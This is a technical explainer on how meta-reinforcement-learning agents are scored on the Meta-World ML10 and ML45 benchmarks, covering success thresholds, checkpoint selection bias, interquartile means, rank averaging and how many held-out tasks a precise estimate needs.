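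The agent gets little practice on each new task compared with what ordinary training needs. The guide sets the length of a scored episode at 500 steps by default. If adaptation episodes have the same length, the agent gets at most 5,000 steps of practice on each task. PPO had 20 million steps to learn a single family, which is 4,000 times as many. An agent with no useful prior knowledge has little chance of learning a new family in 5,000 steps, so the test measures transfer from the training families.

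Researchers can change how much practice the agent gets without changing the name of the test. By default, the agent collects ten episodes and adapts to them once, but the software accepts any number of these cycles, so two would give the agent 20 episodes of practice. The number of scored episodes has also varied. Yu and colleagues ran their original methods with a software library called garage. By default, its evaluator also allows ten exploration episodes, but it then scores only one.

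The guide's pseudocode can also mislead researchers who write their own version of the test. It scores the adapted agent with a routine from the multi-task tests, which changes the goal position before every episode. If they followed it literally, the agent would adapt to one position and then be scored on others. The guide's text makes clear that all three scored episodes use the position the agent adapted to.

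### The original results

In the 2021 revision of their paper, Yu and colleagues evaluated four multi-task methods and three meta-learning methods (MAML, RL² and PEARL), with ten seeds each. On ML1, RL² did best at new positions and PEARL did worst, possibly because the network it uses to infer the task was hard to train. Yu and colleagues saw room for improvement even on this test, the simplest.

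The table below gives the results for ML10 and ML45 in per cent. Each figure is the average of the highest success rates the method reached. The generalisation gap is the training score minus the score on held-out families, in percentage points.

| Method | ML10 training | ML10 held-out | ML10 gap | ML45 training | ML45 held-out | ML45 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4 | 31.6 | 12.8 | 40.7 | 39.9 | 0.8 |
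| RL² | 86.9 | 35.8 | 51.1 | 70.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| PEARL | 23.2 | 13.0 | 10.2 | 14.5 | 22.0 | −7.5 |

The paper's body text swaps two of these numbers, giving MAML the higher score on the held-out families of ML10. The text is probably wrong, because RL² has the higher score in both the paper's table and its chart.

RL² had a success rate of 86.9% on ML10's training families, which shows that a single network could learn ten families well. Its main weakness on ML10 was therefore transfer to new families, even though four of the five held-out families closely resemble a training family. PEARL struggled even with the training families, succeeding in less than a quarter of its attempts.

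A small gap between training and held-out scores is not necessarily a good sign. On ML45, MAML did about as well on the held-out families as on the training families, but it had learned the training families only moderately well. PEARL did better on the held-out families than on the training families, which can happen if the five held-out families are easier for a method than the average of the 45 training families. This doesn't mean that PEARL generalised better than RL², which scored higher on both sets.

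The table also can't show whether more training families help, because ML10 and ML45 differ in both their training families and their test families. From ML10 to ML45, MAML's score on held-out families rose from 31.6% to 39.9%, while RL²'s fell from 35.8% to 33.3%, so their ranking reversed.

Neither ranking reliably shows which method is better. When McLean and colleagues reran both methods in 2025, with ten seeds and the reward functions from the 2021 revision, they found no statistical difference between MAML and RL² on ML10 or ML45. They describe the overall performance of both as modest.

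## What exactly does the mean success rate average?

With ten seeds, an ML10 experiment produces 6,000 scored episodes, which a paper usually reports as one percentage. Even for the same agents, that percentage can change depending on what counts as success, which stage of training the researchers score, and how they combine tasks and runs.

### When an episode counts as a success

At each time step, Meta-World's software sets a success flag to 1 if the object, or the gripper in a reaching task, is within some threshold $\varepsilon$ of the goal, and to 0 otherwise. If $d_t$ is the distance at step $t$, the score of an episode with $L$ steps is typically

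$$x=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \min_{1\le t\le L} d_t\le\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The formula uses the smallest distance because the Farama Foundation counts an episode as a success if the flag is 1 at any step, even if it is 0 at the end.

The threshold can change the score a great deal. Suppose an agent's closest distance to the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 20 cm across episodes. The agent succeeds in 25% of episodes with a threshold of 5 cm and in 50% with a threshold of 10 cm. Success rates from benchmarks with different thresholds are therefore not directly comparable.

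Counting success at any step gives a score at least as high as counting it only at the last step. The two scores differ when the agent reaches the goal and then loses it, for example by pushing a puck past the target. The choice between them makes little difference for a door that stays shut. It matters more for reaching, where an arm can sweep through the region of possible goals until it passes close enough to the hidden one. To succeed at the last step, the arm would have to stop there, so it would usually need to learn from the rewards where the goal is.

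This rule has confused users of the benchmark. In a discussion reposted by Lightrun as *Reproducing Figure 11 and reporting success rate*, a user asked whether their code measured success correctly. The code summed the flag over all time steps and divided by the number of episodes. If an episode continues after the first success, an arm that stays at the goal for 300 steps adds 300 to the total instead of 1. In January 2022, the maintainer krzentner clarified that an episode is successful if the flag ever becomes 1.

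The Farama Foundation's evaluation code avoids this error by ending each episode at the first success. But ending episodes early makes the average return, which the code also reports, harder to interpret. With rewards of at most 10 per step, an agent that solves a task in 50 steps collects no more than 500, while an agent that stays near the goal for 500 steps without succeeding, earning 5 per step, collects 2,500.

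### From episodes to one number

Let $x_{r,f,g,e}$ be the score of episode $e$ at goal position $g$ of task family $f$ in run $r$. The mean success rate is

$$M=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\;\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\;\frac{1}{GE}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{e=1}^{E}x_{r,f,g,e}$$

The two inner sums give the success rate on one family in one run. Averaging over the $F$ families gives the run's score, and averaging over the $R$ runs gives the method's score. On ML10, one extra success raises a run's score by 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. A run that always solves a family scores 20 points higher than one that never solves it, if their other results are the same.

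Because every family has the same number of episodes, pooling all the episodes gives the same result as averaging the family scores. The results can differ when the numbers are unequal. For example, if one family had 400 episodes and the other four had 50 each, an agent that solved only the large family would score 67% with pooling but 20% with averaging.

Weighting the tasks equally is also a choice, and it makes closing a door count as much as placing an object on a shelf, even if one is harder or matters more to a user.

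### Why researchers report success and not return

Returns are also hard to average, because reward scales can differ between task families. According to McLean and colleagues, the original reward for picking up and placing an object reached about 1,200 per time step, while the revised rewards have a maximum of 10. Suppose one family had a maximum of 1,200 and another had a maximum of 10. An improvement of 1% of the maximum on the first would add 12 per step, which is more than the whole range of the second. The average return would then barely reflect performance on the second family. Success rates range from 0 to 100% for every family.

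The disadvantage of a yes-or-no score is that it discards much of what happened. An agent that succeeds at step 490 gets the same score as one that succeeds at step 40. With a threshold of 5 cm, missing by 6 cm counts the same as missing by 30 cm. An agent that always grasps the object but drops it on the way to the goal scores 0%, the same as an agent that never touches it.

This loss matters most on held-out families, where success is often rare and partial progress may be the only sign that anything transferred from training. The Farama Foundation's code also gives the average return for each family. Comparing these returns can reveal some of the progress made by agents that never succeed on a family.

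### Different behaviour, same mean

Very different agents can score 20% on five families. One agent might always solve one family and never solve the others. Another might solve every family in one attempt out of five. A third might solve 8 of the 40 positions in each family every time and fail at the other 32. The first is useful to anyone who needs that one skill. The second might be useful if a robot can safely try again after a failure, but retrying wouldn't help the third at the positions where it always fails.

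The same ambiguity arises between runs. If two of ten runs produce agents that solve every task and the other eight produce agents that solve none, the mean is again 20%. The method can then produce an excellent agent, but not reliably, and a researcher could train several agents and keep a good one.

*Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) found that MAML's success after adaptation varied widely between tasks. Reporting the success rate for each held-out family would reveal such differences, and the standard evaluation code already calculates this rate. Reporting the scores of individual runs would show whether a method works reliably or only occasionally.

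### The final score or the best score

Researchers usually test an agent at intervals during meta-training, which gives them a score for each version, or checkpoint. They can report the last checkpoint's score or the highest score of any checkpoint. The original Meta-World results for ML10 and ML45 are averages of the highest scores.

The highest score tends to be too high because picking the maximum favours lucky errors, as it does when researchers publish the best of several versions of a method. Suppose an agent has the same true success rate $\mu$ at $K$ checkpoints, and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected maximum is

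$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{k\le K}\hat M_k\right]=\mu+c_K\,\sigma,\qquad c_{10}\approx1.54,\quad c_{100}\approx2.51,\quad c_{1000}\approx3.24$$

where $\hat M_k$ is the measured score at checkpoint $k$. With a true success rate of 30% and a standard error of 5 points, 100 checks give an expected maximum of about 42.5%, although the agent never improved. An error of this size is realistic for a small test. If a score comes from 120 independent episodes, as it might on ML1, the standard error at 30% is already about 4 points.

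Real checkpoints are not independent. Neighbouring ones have similar weights and may be tested on the same positions, so their errors are often similar. This makes the bias smaller than in the example but doesn't remove it.

The bias can also reverse a comparison between methods, because noisier scores have higher maxima. Suppose one method has a true success rate of 30% with a standard error of 2 points, and another has a true rate of 28% with a standard error of 5 points. After 100 independent checks, their expected maxima are about 35% and 40.5%, so the worse method appears clearly better. Testing one method more often than another gives it a similar advantage.

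With several task families, it also matters whether researchers average the scores across families before or after taking the maximum over checkpoints. Suppose an agent solves only door-close at one checkpoint and only drawer-open at a later one. Its average over the two families is 50% at both checkpoints, so the best average is 50%. But if researchers take the best score for each family and then average, they get 100%, which the agent didn't reach at either checkpoint.

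It can still be reasonable to look at the best checkpoint, because an agent may get worse at new tasks as it specialises in the training tasks, and the last checkpoint then understates what the method can produce. But if performance has levelled off, the best checkpoint scores highest mostly because its measurement was lucky. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, success on the test tasks levelled off while performance on the training tasks kept improving.

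Validation tasks solve this problem too, because errors in the validation scores affect which checkpoint researchers choose but don't inflate its score on the test tasks. Choosing a checkpoint this way is also closer to real use, since someone with a new task doesn't know how well each checkpoint will do on it until they try them.

ML10 leaves 35 of Meta-World's 50 families unused, so researchers could validate on some of those without removing any from training. ML45 uses all 50, so they would have to take validation families from the training set. In both cases, the checkpoint that scores best on the validation families may not score best on the test families, but its test score would be an unbiased measure of its performance.

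If researchers have no validation tasks, they can fix the length of training in advance and report the last checkpoint's success rate. Averaging the success rates of the last few checkpoints reduces noise without favouring checkpoints that scored well by chance.

### What the interquartile mean leaves out

McLean and colleagues compare methods by the interquartile mean (IQM) instead of a simple average. The IQM is the average of the scores left after removing the lowest and highest quarters, so unusual runs affect it less. If nine runs score 30% and one scores 90%, the mean is 36% but the IQM is 30%.

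The IQM depends on which scores the researcher sorts. They can average the families within each run and then take the IQM of the run scores, or they can pool the scores of every family in every run, which gives 50 scores for five families and ten runs. Pooling can remove whole families from the result, because the highest and lowest scores may come from easy and hard families rather than from unusual runs.

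Suppose that in all ten runs, an agent always solves two of the five families and never solves the other three. Of the 50 pooled scores, 20 are 100% and 30 are 0%. The IQM drops the top and bottom quarters, which removes 12.5 scores of each kind (one score of each kind is half-counted). This leaves 7.5 perfect scores out of 25, so the IQM is 30%, while the mean is 40%. More generally, if a share $q$ of the scores are 100% and the rest are 0%, the pooled IQM is $2q-\tfrac12$ for $q$ between ¼ and ¾. It is 0% below that range and 100% above it.

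| Families always solved, out of five | Mean | IQM of run scores | IQM of pooled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With pooled scores, an agent that masters one new family gets the same score as an agent that masters none, and an agent that always fails at one family gets a perfect score. The effect is similar when an agent almost always or almost never solves a family. Pooling is therefore a poor way to measure how many families an agent can handle when the test has only a few.

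McLean and colleagues define their metric as the mean success rate across all evaluation tasks and report results over ten seeds. This suggests that they average over tasks first and then take the IQM of the run scores, which would avoid the distortion in the last column. But their description doesn't make the order certain, so their scores could still be distorted.

### When the average and the ranks disagree

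Another way to combine results is to rank the methods on each task family and average the ranks. This can produce a different winner, as it did for GLiBRL, a method that You and Kurniawati introduced. Like VariBAD, GLiBRL keeps an estimate of the hidden task and updates it at every step. VariBAD approximates this update with a trained network, while GLiBRL uses a model simple enough to compute it with an exact formula.

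You and Kurniawati compared GLiBRL with seven other methods on ML10 and ML45, scoring the agents without any earlier practice on the new task. GLiBRL had the highest overall IQM success rate on both tests. They also ranked seven of the eight methods on each held-out family; the eighth had no suitable results for individual families. A rank of 1 is best, and the figures are averages over training. The table shows four of the methods on ML10, including ECET, which learns from the agent's history across episodes.

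| Held-out family | GLiBRL | MAML | RL² | ECET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door-close | 1.48 | 2.19 | 3.62 | 4.38 |
| drawer-open | 1.76 | 2.90 | 1.62 | 4.10 |
| lever-pull | 3.38 | 2.57 | 3.52 | 1.71 |
| shelf-place | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.14 |
| sweep-into | 4.43 | 2.14 | 5.29 | 1.38 |
| Average | 2.50 | 2.25 | 3.10 | 2.54 |

MAML has the best average rank, although GLiBRL has the highest overall success rate. GLiBRL does very well on door-close and drawer-open but poorly on sweep-into, while MAML is never worse than third on average. Ranks ignore the size of a lead, so a large lead on two families can raise a method's average success rate a lot without giving it the best average rank. The ranks also include early checkpoints, which favors methods that learn quickly.

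The ranks on shelf-place are misleading. Five of the seven methods have the same average rank, 1.43, so they were almost certainly tied throughout training. Most likely, all five had a success rate of zero, since they would hardly keep reaching the same positive score. If so, GLiBRL got a better rank for failing at shelf-place than for succeeding at door-close, where it was the best method. Without shelf-place, MAML would still be ahead, with an average rank of 2.45 compared with 2.76 for GLiBRL.

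The same thing seems to have happened with bin-picking on ML45, where ECET has a rank of 1.00 and the other six methods all have 1.75. They would get this average if they tied for second place behind ECET at three quarters of the checkpoints and tied with it for first at the rest. This could happen if ECET sometimes succeeded and the others never did, so 1.75 probably reflects complete failure here, even though it looks like a good rank out of seven.

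On ML45, GLiBRL has the best average rank, 2.32, ahead of MAML's 2.48. It ranks first on door-lock and door-unlock but shares last place on box-close with MAML and VariBAD. Its lead therefore comes from two closely related families, so the average rank is weaker evidence of broad ability than it appears.

You and Kurniawati also used different versions of GLiBRL for the two tests. On ML10 they used a simpler version that treats the errors in its predictions as independent, and on ML45 they used one that allows those errors to be correlated. In their own comparison, each version had the higher success rate on the test they used it for. If that comparison used the test families, choosing the better version gave GLiBRL a small advantage, for the same reason that picking the best checkpoint does. With only two versions, the expected gain is at most about 0.56 standard errors if they are equally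 good and the errors in their measured success rates are independent.

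## Why do a few held-out tasks give a noisy estimate, and how many would be enough?

With ten runs, an ML10 score averages 6,000 episodes, but all of them come from the same five task families. An agent's success rate can differ much more between families than between runs, so the score provides effectively five observations of how the agent would do on new families in general.

### Four sources of noise

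Suppose researchers train $S$ agents with different seeds and test each one on the same $T$ tasks, with $E$ episodes per task. (Here $T$ is a number of tasks.) On ML10 and ML45, each of the $T$ tasks is a whole family, because success at 40 positions of a door is weak evidence about levers. The score of one episode, 1 for success and 0 for failure, is then a sum of five parts:

$$x_{tse}=\mu+a_t+b_s+c_{ts}+e_{tse}$$

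The constant $\mu$ is the method's average success rate over all possible tasks and seeds, which is what the researchers want to estimate. The deviation $a_t$ is positive for tasks that are easy for the method, and $b_s$ is positive when a run produces an agent that is better than usual across tasks. The interaction $c_{ts}$ is luck specific to one run and one task. For example, a run may happen to learn a good grasp and so do unusually well at placing objects on shelves. The residual $e_{tse}$ varies from episode to episode.

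If the tasks and seeds are independent random draws, these deviations are uncorrelated. Averaging $n$ independent deviations divides their variance by $n$, and the mean success rate $M$ averages $T$ values of $a_t$, $S$ values of $b_s$, $TS$ values of $c_{ts}$ and $TSE$ values of $e_{tse}$. Its variance is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(M)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{T}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{TS}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{TSE}$$

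and its standard error is the square root of this. Extra seeds shrink every term except the first, and extra episodes shrink only the last.

On ML10 the episode term is small, so the calculations below leave it out. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 50 percentage points. The three scored episodes at one position may all end the same way, so it is safer to count only the 40 positions per family. If each of ten runs draws its own positions, the term is at most $50^2/(5\times10\times40)=1.25$, which by itself would give a standard error of about 1.1 points.

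For the other terms, this example uses standard deviations of 18 points between tasks, 5 between seeds and 10 for their interaction. The 18-point figure comes from a real test described below, and the other two are illustrative. The table gives the standard error of the mean success rate in percentage points.

| Tasks | 1 seed | 10 seeds | 20 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
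| 10 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

With five tasks and ten seeds, the task term makes up 94% of the variance. Doubling the seeds only reduces the standard error from 8.3 to 8.2, while doubling the tasks reduces it to 6.0. A single run tested on ten tasks gives as precise an estimate as 20 runs tested on five, with a twentieth of the training.

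Adding tasks doesn't remove the error that comes from using only one seed. In the first column, the standard error never falls below 5 points however many tasks the test has, because all the scores come from the same training run. A single run also can't show how much results vary between runs. VariBAD learned one task on only 6 of 20 seeds, so a single run could have made it look either able or unable to learn that task.

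### Five scores with a mean of 13.2%

The 18-point figure comes from *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, which gives MAML's final success rate on each held-out family. The table lists these rates next to the most similar training families.

| Held-out family | Success | Closest training family | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| door-close | 42% | door-open | 80% |
| sweep-into | 20% | sweep | 25% |
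| drawer-open | 4% | drawer-close | 55% |
| shelf-place | 0% | pick-place | not reported |
| lever-pull | 0% | none obvious | |

The mean over the held-out families is 13.2%. The standard deviation between them and the resulting standard error are

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{28.8^2+6.8^2+9.2^2+13.2^2+13.2^2}{4}}\approx18.1,\qquad \frac{s}{\sqrt5}\approx8.1$$

With many observations, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the mean. With five, it extends 2.78, the value from Student's t-distribution, because the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate. The interval is 13.2% plus or minus about 22 points.

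That interval runs from −9% to 36%, but a success rate can't be negative. The t-interval works well for roughly normal data, and these scores are skewed, with two zeros and one value far above the rest. The mean depends heavily on door-close. Leaving it out lowers the mean to 6%, while leaving out one of the families at zero raises it to 16.5%.

A bootstrap interval avoids the impossible values. It is calculated from the means of new samples drawn, with replacement, from the observed scores. Five scores allow 3,125 equally likely ordered samples, and the middle 95% of their means lie between 0.8% and 29.2%. This interval is narrower than the t-interval, but no resample can include a family on which MAML scores above 42% or a kind of failure absent from these five families. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons but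 warns that it generally needs more data points than the t-interval. With five skewed scores, neither method gives a trustworthy 95% interval.

The choice of families is a more serious problem than the choice of interval. Both methods treat the five scores as a random sample, but Yu and colleagues picked the families by hand and, for most of them, included a closely related family in training. If families without a related training family are harder, the true average over robot manipulation tasks could be well below 13%, and no calculation from these five scores alone could detect this.

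The interval may also leave out variation between training runs. The study doesn't state how many runs the scores come from. If they all come from one run, an unusually good or bad agent would have shifted all five scores together, and the differences between the scores can't show such a shift.

A spread of 18 points is not unusually large. The eight training families with published scores in the same study range from 0% to 80%, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

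### What an error bar over seeds covers

Most published error bars in reinforcement learning show variation between runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote" and defines the standard error as the standard deviation of the final scores divided by the square root of the number of seeds.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, did much to make such confidence intervals common. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then looked at what researchers would have concluded from only a few of those runs. They found that reliably estimating the median score across games would take 50 to 100 runs, while published work typically used three to ten. Since few laboratories can do that many runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommended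 reporting the interquartile mean with a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap.

For each task, the stratified bootstrap draws the original number of runs with replacement. It computes the overall score from these draws, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Every resample includes every task, so the interval estimates how much the score might vary with new runs on the same tasks. Agarwal and colleagues likewise define the true score as the one that unlimited runs on these tasks would give. As the number of runs grows, the interval shrinks towards zero, even if the benchmark has only five tasks.

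In the running example, the standard error on five fixed tasks with ten seeds is $\sqrt{25/10+100/50}\approx2.1$ points. For new tasks drawn from the same distribution, the standard error is 8.3 points, about four times as large. McLean and colleagues and You and Kurniawati follow Agarwal and colleagues' recommendations for their ML10 and ML45 results, with ten seeds and 95% intervals. Those intervals help readers judge whether a result would hold up in new runs on these families.

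Meta-RL also violates the stratified bootstrap's assumption that run-to-run variation is independent across tasks. The assumption holds on Atari, where researchers train a separate agent for each game, but not on ML10, where they test each agent on all five families. Drawing runs separately for each family mixes scores from different agents, so variation that the families share partly averages out and the standard error is too small. In the example, it would be about $\sqrt{(25+100)/50}\approx1.6$ points instead of 2.1. Drawing whole runs, which keeps each agent's five scores together, avoids this error.

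Some error bars also leave out variation between meta-training runs. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of learning parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm, such as the rule that updates an agent's weights. This kind of meta-learning can take thousands of months of computing time on Google's specialised chips, so they followed common practice and meta-trained each algorithm on one seed. They then evaluated it on 16 environment seeds and calculated stratified bootstrap intervals from the results.

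Goldie and colleagues' intervals show how much the results of one learned algorithm vary when it trains new agents, but not how much a second meta-training would differ from the first. In the running example, a single meta-training leaves a standard error of $\sqrt{25+100/5}\approx6.7$ points even on five fixed tasks, and repeating the evaluation doesn't reduce it. Goldie and colleagues found that when the learned part was a penalty on large policy changes, versions proposed by a language model did worst on the training environments and best on new ones. The 16 seeds support that conclusion for the particular algorithms they obtained, but are weaker evidence about the methods that produced those algorithms. However, they also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on luck, which is that the language model's proposals stayed close to PPO, and PPO works in many environments.

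### Are the tasks a target or a sample?

Statisticians call a factor fixed when the levels in the experiment are the only ones of interest, and random when they stand for a larger set. There is a good case for treating the tasks as fixed. Every method on ML10 is tested on the same five families, so a researcher who only asks which method scores higher on ML10 has to generalise to new runs but not to new tasks. Nobody drew the five families from a population, so an interval for "new families" also has no well-defined quantity to estimate.

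Researchers rarely care about ML10 for its own sake. They hold out task families to find out whether an agent can adapt to tasks it has never seen, and a robot that could handle only the five held-out ones would be of little use. If the claim is about new tasks, the uncertainty estimate should account for how much the result depends on which tasks were held out.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about experiments on language in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs, and times 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. If the significance test accounts only for variation between people, a positive result means that new people would probably show the same difference on the same words. It doesn't show that the difference would hold for other words, because the 20 nouns might happen to be easy.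 Clark argued that experimenters should treat both people and words as samples. In meta-RL, the seeds correspond to the people and the held-out tasks to the words.

Clark proposed a simple way to combine the two. One test statistic, $F_1$, measures the effect against variation between people, and another, $F_2$, measures it against variation between words. The combined statistic

$$\min F'=\frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2}$$

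is smaller than either, so an effect has to be large compared with both kinds of variation to count as significant. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments to see how often each test finds an effect that doesn't exist. In extreme cases, $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. The combined test avoided this but was very conservative when the words differed little or when the effect was similar for everyone.

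The same thing can happen on a benchmark. Suppose two methods succeed equally often on average over all families, but the difference between them varies from family to family with a standard deviation of 12 points. A researcher tests both on five randomly drawn families and declares a winner if the difference is significant at the 5% level, counting only the variation between seeds. With the seed and interaction figures used above, the researcher would declare a winner in about 34% of such experiments with ten seeds per method, 47% with 20 and 73% with 100. More seeds make the problem worse because they give a more precise estimate of the difference on these five families, which is real but wouldn't carry over to other families.

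Researchers who evaluate language models face a similar problem. Some tests ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) addresses this by adapting clustered standard errors, which treat related answers as a group instead of as separate pieces of evidence. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, Miller found that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

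The difference can be even larger on ML10. If 600 scored episodes with a success rate of 13.2% were independent, the standard error would be 1.4 points. Treating each family as a cluster gives 8.1 points, as in the MAML example, which is almost six times as much. About 17 independent episodes, each from a different family, would estimate the success rate on new families just as precisely.

Clustering isn't always right, and economists have debated when to use it. Abadie and colleagues argue in a 2022 paper, which Miller cites, that it depends partly on whether the clusters in the data are a sample from a larger set. A paper on ML10 can therefore justify either approach, as long as its conclusion matches. An interval over seeds supports the claim that a method does better on these five families, but a claim about new families needs an interval that includes the variation between families.

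### How many tasks would be enough?

If the task term dominates, the number of tasks needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus $w$ points is roughly

$$T\approx\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma_{\text{task}}}{w}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 18 points, getting an interval of ±5 points takes about 50 tasks, and getting ±10 takes about 13. Halving the width takes four times as many tasks.

The number of tasks needed depends strongly on how much success rates vary between tasks, which researchers don't know in advance. If the standard deviation is 29 points, as it was across the MAML study's training families, estimating the mean to within ±5 points requires about 130 tasks. The worst case is a method that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The standard deviation is then 50 points, and the same precision requires 384 tasks.

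The figure of 50 also leaves out variation between seeds. With ten seeds and the earlier assumptions, 50 tasks give an interval of about ±6. Narrowing that to ±5 would take 83 tasks with ten seeds or 63 with 20. Adding seeds becomes worthwhile again once a test has dozens of tasks.

Meta-World has only 50 task families, so a single fixed split into training and test families can't reach this precision for families in general. Researchers can still get much more out of the benchmark than they do now.

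### Comparing two methods on the same tasks

A researcher can find out which of two methods is better without a precise score for either, by testing both on the same tasks, subtracting their scores task by task, and averaging the differences. A task that is hard for both methods lowers both scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out when they are subtracted.

Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 18 points between tasks, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. The differences between the methods' scores on each task then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times18^2\times(1-0.8)}\approx11.4$ points. Ignoring the variation between seeds, about 20 tasks are enough to estimate the average difference to within ±5 points. With no correlation, about 100 would be needed. Pairing the scores requires no extra test runs if both methods were tested on the same tasks,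 but researchers need the score for each task, and many papers only publish the average.

The benefit is smaller when methods succeed on different tasks, as GLiBRL and MAML do. In You and Kurniawati's average ranks, GLiBRL beats MAML on four of the ten held-out families in ML10 and ML45, loses on three and ties on three. All four wins involve doors or drawers. GLiBRL's higher overall success rate is therefore weak evidence that it would beat MAML on a new family, though stronger evidence if the family has a hinge or a lock.

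With only five families, even winning all of them is not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level under a sign test, which only counts wins. If each method were equally likely to win each family, one or the other would win all five with a probability of $2/2^5$, or 6.25%. With six families, the probability of a clean sweep would be about 3%.

### Finding more test tasks

McLean and colleagues' software accepts custom test sets, so researchers could test an ML10 agent on all 40 families outside its training set. With ten seeds and the earlier assumptions, the standard error would fall from 8.3 to 3.3 points without more training.

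Testing on 40 families with the standard procedure and 500 steps per episode would take 20,800 episodes per run, or 10.4 million steps, compared with 20 million steps of ML10 training in the paper by You and Kurniawati. Using 10 positions per family instead of 40 would cut the testing to 2.6 million steps and lose almost no precision. The larger drawback is that the scores would no longer be comparable with published ML10 results. The additional families would probably also be harder, because nobody chose the training set to resemble them.

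ML45 uses all 50 families, but its split is only one of 2,118,760 ways to hold out 5 of them. Researchers could instead rotate the held-out set. They would divide the families into ten groups of five, train ten agents that each leave out a different group, and test each agent on the group it left out. Every family would then be held out once. This takes ten meta-training runs, as many as McLean and colleagues use for ten seeds on the fixed split.

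Under the earlier assumptions, rotation would reduce the standard error to

$$\sqrt{\frac{18^2}{50}+\frac{5^2}{10}+\frac{10^2}{50}}\approx3.3\text{ points}$$

compared with 8.3 for ten seeds on one split. The formula is somewhat optimistic because any two of the ten training sets share 40 of their 45 families, so the agents aren't fully independent. Rotation also mixes the effects of seeds and splits, since each split has only one run. To separate them, researchers would need at least two runs per split, which doubles the cost. McLean and colleagues' multi-task runs on 50 families took about 25 hours each on one high-end graphics processor. If meta-training takes about as long, ten runs come to roughly ten days on one processor and 20 runs to three weeks.

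Rotation also means that the average describes how well a training method does across many splits, not just on one fixed split. Researchers would have to choose settings such as the learning rate before they start, or they would end up tuning the method on all 50 families.

Generators can supply far more test tasks. Nikulin and colleagues tested on 4,096 generated tasks with unseen kinds of goal. With this many independent draws, the task term contributes less than 0.8 points even in the worst case, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the seeds. But the estimate holds only for tasks the generator produces, so a rough score on tasks with doors and drawers may be more useful to someone who builds robots than a precise score on grid puzzles.

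### Reporting each family separately

Publishing the score of every held-out family requires no new experiments, and with five families a short table is enough. For benchmarks with dozens of tasks, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a performance profile, a curve showing the share of scores above each threshold.

Reporting a score for each task doesn't make the average more precise, but it lets readers check a paper's explanations. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* attributes MAML's 42% on door-close to the task's similarity to door-open. This explanation also fits sweep-into, but the drawer scores don't support it. MAML reached 55% on closing drawers and only 4% on opening them, possibly because only opening requires a grasp. Readers couldn't check the explanation this way if they saw only the mean of 13.2%.

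Reporting more numbers also makes it more likely that some difference will appear by luck. Comparing seven methods with one another on each of five families takes 105 comparisons, and at the 5% level about five of them would look significant even if all the methods were equally good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, for instance with the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With only ten seeds, few differences on single families would remain significant after such a strict correction, so most of them are better treated as hypotheses to test on other families.

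### Scoring behaviour instead of counting successes

In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) instead propose checking every state that an agent passes through. They argue that counting successes requires tests in many environments and doesn't reveal which actions caused a failure.

It applies to sequences of related tasks in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. A fixed rule turns each task into the next. In one example, a car has to drive around an obstacle to a goal, and both the starting point and the goal move one unit left with each task.

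A certificate is a function $C(s,i)$ that assigns a number to state $s$ in task $i$. Along demonstrations of successful behaviour, the number must stay at or above zero and fall by at least a small fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches the goal. It must also fall from one task to the next and be negative in unsafe states. A path that meets these conditions has to reach the goal, because the number can't keep falling by at least a fixed amount and stay at or above zero forever. The path also can't pass through an unsafe state on the way, because the number would be negative there.

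Subramanian and colleagues train a neural network to act as the certificate, using demonstrations from a planner on the first four or five tasks in a sequence. They run each agent on later tasks and calculate the percentage of states that violate the conditions. In experiments with a simulated car and two robot arms, agents with fewer violations also solved more of the unseen tasks. The agents included MAML and VariBAD. Each experiment had 6 or 15 unseen tasks and ten repetitions.

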